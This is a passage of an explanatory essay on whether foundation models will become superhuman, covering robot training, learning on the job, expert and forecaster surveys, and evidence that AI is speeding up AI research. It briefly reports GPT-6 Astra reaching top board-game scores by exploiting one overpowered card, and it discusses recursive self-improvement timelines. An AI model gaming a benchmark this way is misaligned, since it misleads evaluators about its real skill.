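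Collecting demonstrations is slow, but it may not be prohibitively expensive. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations of a task take ten hours. Covering 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, which a large company could easily pay for. The cost would be higher in practice, because a robot also has to handle different keys, locks and kitchens.

Demonstrations given by remote control are also limited because the person giving them is probably clumsier than they would be with their own hands. As with other kinds of imitation, copying many demonstrations may remove scattered mistakes, but to become better than the best craftspeople, a robot would probably have to practise and learn from the results.

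A robot learning in simulation can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. *Simulation and Human Mocap*, an online primer, describes HOVER, a neural network from Nvidia and its collaborators that learned to control a humanoid's whole body in simulation and then worked on a real robot without further training. Simulation prepares robots better for walking than for tying a rubbish bag, because a program can calculate the movement of rigid limbs much more accurately than the way thin plastic folds and slips.

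#### Are data and hardware the only obstacles?

Supporters of the approach can argue that robots are where language models were before developers had enough text, and that the same kind of training would work once there was enough robot data and the hands were good enough. The key and peanut butter results support this, because more demonstrations solved problems that had seemed to need a new type of sensor. Models' ability to reuse what they have learned also supports it. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

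The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees about the role of language, which he said is "not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way" (quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*). The results from Anthropic's red team partly support him, since the models depended on a separate controller for balance and movement. But a robot also has to understand what someone wants and work out where the dustpan is likely to be, and internet data helps with both. *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025) describes how Google's team, while preparing its first Gemini Robotics models in 2025, tested a robot on tasks and objects it hadn't seen before.

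Even if the supporters are right, internet data wouldn't be enough for physical work. A system trained on text, pictures, robot recordings and simulations would still be a foundation model, but much of its physical skill would come from data that developers had to create. If a separate controller did the difficult part, it would be debatable whether the foundation model was superhuman or was only giving instructions to a superhuman controller.

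Better hardware raises a similar issue. A robot's weak hand isn't evidence that the model controlling it is unintelligent. But a system has to complete a task to be better than people at it, so a robot that can't change a patient's dressing still falls short, whether the fault is in its model or its hand.

### Learning on the job

People get much better at a job while they do it. After six months, an architect's assistant knows things that may not be written down anywhere, such as which clients change their minds, which builder needs extra drawings and what the boss means by "nearly finished".

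A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the harness has to carry information from one day to the next by saving notes or earlier conversations and adding them to the model's input. This works well for facts, such as a client's dislike of marble, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The model also has to identify what is worth writing down. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning than when the model could keep only its own notes.

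Some apparent failures to learn are caused by a lack of access to information. Epoch AI looked at ordinary emails that one researcher had received and asked why AI hadn't dealt with them. The AI had no information about whether the researcher wanted a job that someone had mentioned, when they were free or what they had discussed with a colleague. Access to a calendar and a record of the conversation would solve much of this without any improvement in the model.

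To test learning more directly, Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that the models showed little sign of learning from experience. Their scores stayed roughly level over 30 playthroughs and far below those of expert players. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part of the game used in the test, and people may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

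After GPT-6 Astra's release, Epoch AI reported that leading models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the top players. But Astra got many of its best scores by exploiting a single overpowered card, which gave it a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Epoch AI has since banned the card. Finding it was clever, and good human players look for such exploits too. However, a high average doesn't show that a model improves with practice, because it may have been good at the game from the start. Testing for improvement requires comparing its first playthrough with its thirtieth.

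The evidence is better for learning within a single long task. *EdgeBench*, from ByteDance's Seed research division, lets agents work for at least 12 hours with feedback on their results. Experts had spent an average of 57.2 hours per task where records of human effort were available. Agents' learning speed on the benchmark's tasks has roughly doubled every three months across successive model generations.

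Twelve hours with frequent feedback is still very different from six months in an office, where a manager may not mention a mistake until the annual review. Agents also have an advantage over people, because every copy can read a useful note that one copy writes, and developers can train the next model on records of the work. A company that releases a new model every few months might make up for much of what each model fails to learn on the job, if its customers are willing to share those records.

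METR measures time horizons by comparing agents with people who are new to a project, which avoids this difference. Researchers could find out how much it matters by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months and comparing only their last week's work.

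## What experts and forecasters expect, and why they disagree

Nobody has compared foundation models with humans across all human tasks, and most existing tests cover only a small part of human work. Forecasts about the rest depend on judgement, and informed people give dates that are decades apart, partly because they are forecasting different things.

### Surveys about different milestones

In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The AAAI published the survey in March 2025 with a panel's report on the future of AI research. According to Teun van der Weij's online summary of the results, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies.

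The survey predates most of the relevant results, including the week-long coding tasks and the 2026 proofs. The reasons for doubt are easier to check than the conclusion. The panel's 24 researchers identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and interaction with the physical world, among others, according to The Decoder. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but they still learn little from practice and do most household tasks unreliably. Someone who expected a new method to overcome these weaknesses could have agreed with the 76% and still expected superhuman AI.

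The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI much more precisely. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

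Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups' answers, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes.

| Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 475 people, mostly academics (published March 2025) | AGI from scaling current approaches | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
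| AI experts (April–May 2026) | AGI as the institute defined it | Median 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| Superforecasters (April–May 2026) | The same | Median 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| 10,980 American adults (August 2026) | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expected it |
| 1,334 Anthropic staff (August 2026) | The same | 91% expected it |

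One person could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction, because the discovery requires one outstanding success, while AGI requires good work in every office job. Neither milestone requires superhuman performance across all human tasks. A system could meet the institute's definition of AGI even if it did no physical work and did worse than professionals at a tenth of the tasks in every office job.

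The years 2050 and 2047 also overstate the forecasters' confidence, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Under that assumption, the experts' median answers give a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. Someone who gave exactly these answers, along with an 80% chance of AGI this century, would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and reach even odds only around 2058.

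The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. A similarly framed question has caused confusion before, and the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, after critics pointed out an error involving that question.

Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now, so their disagreement is mostly about the future. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers said the same of their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues also found that 59% of staff said AI could cut the time a suitable task takes by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. Staff may know more about what is coming, and coding makes up more of their work. But people who expect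 rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, so a poll of its employees doesn't show what informed people in general believe.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts are specific enough to check already. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best models would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

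METR found in November that the best models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess. Horizons this long are hard to measure, and METR has changed its tasks since January, so she may still be right. But on current figures, she first underestimated progress and then overcorrected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress. When its spring survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. The median expert didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, but if Naam's conversion from other benchmarks is right, OpenAI's best model had passed eight hours by autumn 2026.

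*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes an earlier round in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, about a year later. A 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens early, but both cases suggest that the panel was too cautious about mathematics and coding, where machines can check the answers. They are weaker evidence that its AGI dates are too late, because those dates depend on every kind of office work.

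The well-known forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) erred in the other direction. In its scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought superintelligence would more likely than not take longer. Two of them later checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario required (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that pace, the same transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

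### What the present approach might lack

People at the leading companies tend to think the current approach needs little more. Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of Astra in September. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks and call on other programs where it is weak.

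Language and reasoning are separate in human brains, since people who lose their language after brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation. The models' success in mathematics supports this, but their mistakes in counting objects and judging distances suggest that mastering language doesn't bring every other ability with it.

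Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks text is the wrong thing to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and then plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. They would predict abstractly, ignoring details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

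LeCun has also compared the data that children and models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, they have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes by that age, roughly as much as 22 trillion tokens of text. The comparison shows how much experience text leaves out, and it fits with robots' difficulties with dustpans and light bulbs. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to reason without seeing any of it. Developers can also pretrain foundation models on video, so LeCun's objection applies more strongly to models that learn mainly from text than to foundation models in general.

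Richard Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Silver, objects to relying on human examples at all. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so they disagree with him less than they did. The main remaining difference is that he wants agents to keep learning for as long as they run.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, separates skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With enough practice data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost anything, so skill alone doesn't show that the system could learn something unfamiliar.

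GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and needed fewer actions than the median person, which seriously challenges the view that current models can't learn efficiently. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, still doesn't consider Astra AGI. By Chollet's definition, counting actions within a game measures only part of efficiency, because Astra began with far more training than any human player. That extra training may not matter for most tasks, since a system that needed a thousand lifetimes of practice could still do them better than anyone. It does matter when little practice is possible, as in the first weeks of an epidemic caused by an unknown virus.

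In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a machine can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend largely on changes in people and organisations.

Epoch AI's results support them, since models did better at coding than at open-ended work and none met the standard for employees. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations suggest that models are improving at open-ended work too, though from a low level. The gap between coding and open-ended work can therefore grow even while models get better at both. Slow adoption is a separate matter, because a hospital's reluctance to use a system doesn't show that its doctors are better than the system.

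Even if all these critics are right about today's models, they could be wrong about those of 2030, because AI might speed up AI research enough for researchers to find whatever is missing much sooner than past progress suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI does more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged AI companies to slow down.

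### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

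The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

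Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though he notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that reading. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

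Faster progress can have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for that guess, along with other material.

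Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person rose as the use of agents spread. Human attention became the bottleneck, because even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster AI progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computation and organisational investment.

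However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). The situation may have changed within two months, or he may have meant faster releases rather than faster growth in capability. A measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the October figures could already be out of date.

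The difference between Google and Anthropic could be real, because companies organise their research differently. It could also come from their measurements, since each uses its own index. Either way, we can't yet treat METR's estimate for one company as the pace of the whole industry.

### How much a doubling would mean

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. She wasn't part of METR's team at Anthropic and hadn't seen the removed evidence.

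First, capabilities grow through both more training computation and better software. Suppose each used to provide half of the growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, software progress must become m times as fast, where

0.5 + 0.5m = 2

so m = 3. Other reasonable assumptions give about 2.5. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

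Second, researchers need computation to test their ideas, as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model where both matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to √(labour × computation for experiments). With the same computation, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Third, faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Cotra therefore thinks AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she is very uncertain.

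Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to match her estimate, but self-reports are poor evidence here. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also misjudged their own speed.

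In Cotra's model, acceleration could be hard to sustain. If AI made researchers another ten times as productive but they had no more computation for experiments, software progress would be only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10), before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

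### Why forecasts for 2027 differ

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast five days after METR published its assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.
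- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they also describe as being able to automate all white-collar work. They give a 35% to 65% chance that it will arrive before 2028.

The second milestone comes closer to superhuman breadth than anything in the surveys, because it compares AI with the best people. It still leaves out most physical work, and "virtually all" allows some exceptions.

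METR's assessment was the biggest influence on this forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before, and they extrapolate this and other trends in several ways. If AI's research judgement keeps growing in a straight line at its recent rate, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates gives late 2027.

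Another method uses employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a version of this for coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no speed-up counts as zero, then estimate how often the remainder doubles and extend the trend. The November version gives mid-2028.

These methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent, because they draw heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's index overstates the company's progress, or its employees overstate how much AI helps, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

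METR's result also surprised the forecasters. In August, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If a finding like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing with such a speed-up and a 10% chance without one, someone who began at 4% should move to 25%. Lifland and colleagues moved much further, which is reasonable only if they had also lost confidence in the model behind the 4%. They do think the model was wrong, but haven't settled on why.

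Others think the forecasters should have expected the result. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default.

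Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely AI is to make huge gains through a feedback loop in which it improves its own software with a fixed amount of computation. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the chance of this over the next three years is 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think the evidence so far justifies that much confidence, while Kokotajlo expects that once AI has automated AI research, problems such as models' need for vast amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly.

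Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he is not pessimistic about current methods. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both arrive by then and the superintelligence Kokotajlo forecasts does not, Erdil's position will look much stronger, although a delay of a year or two would still fit Kokotajlo's forecast.
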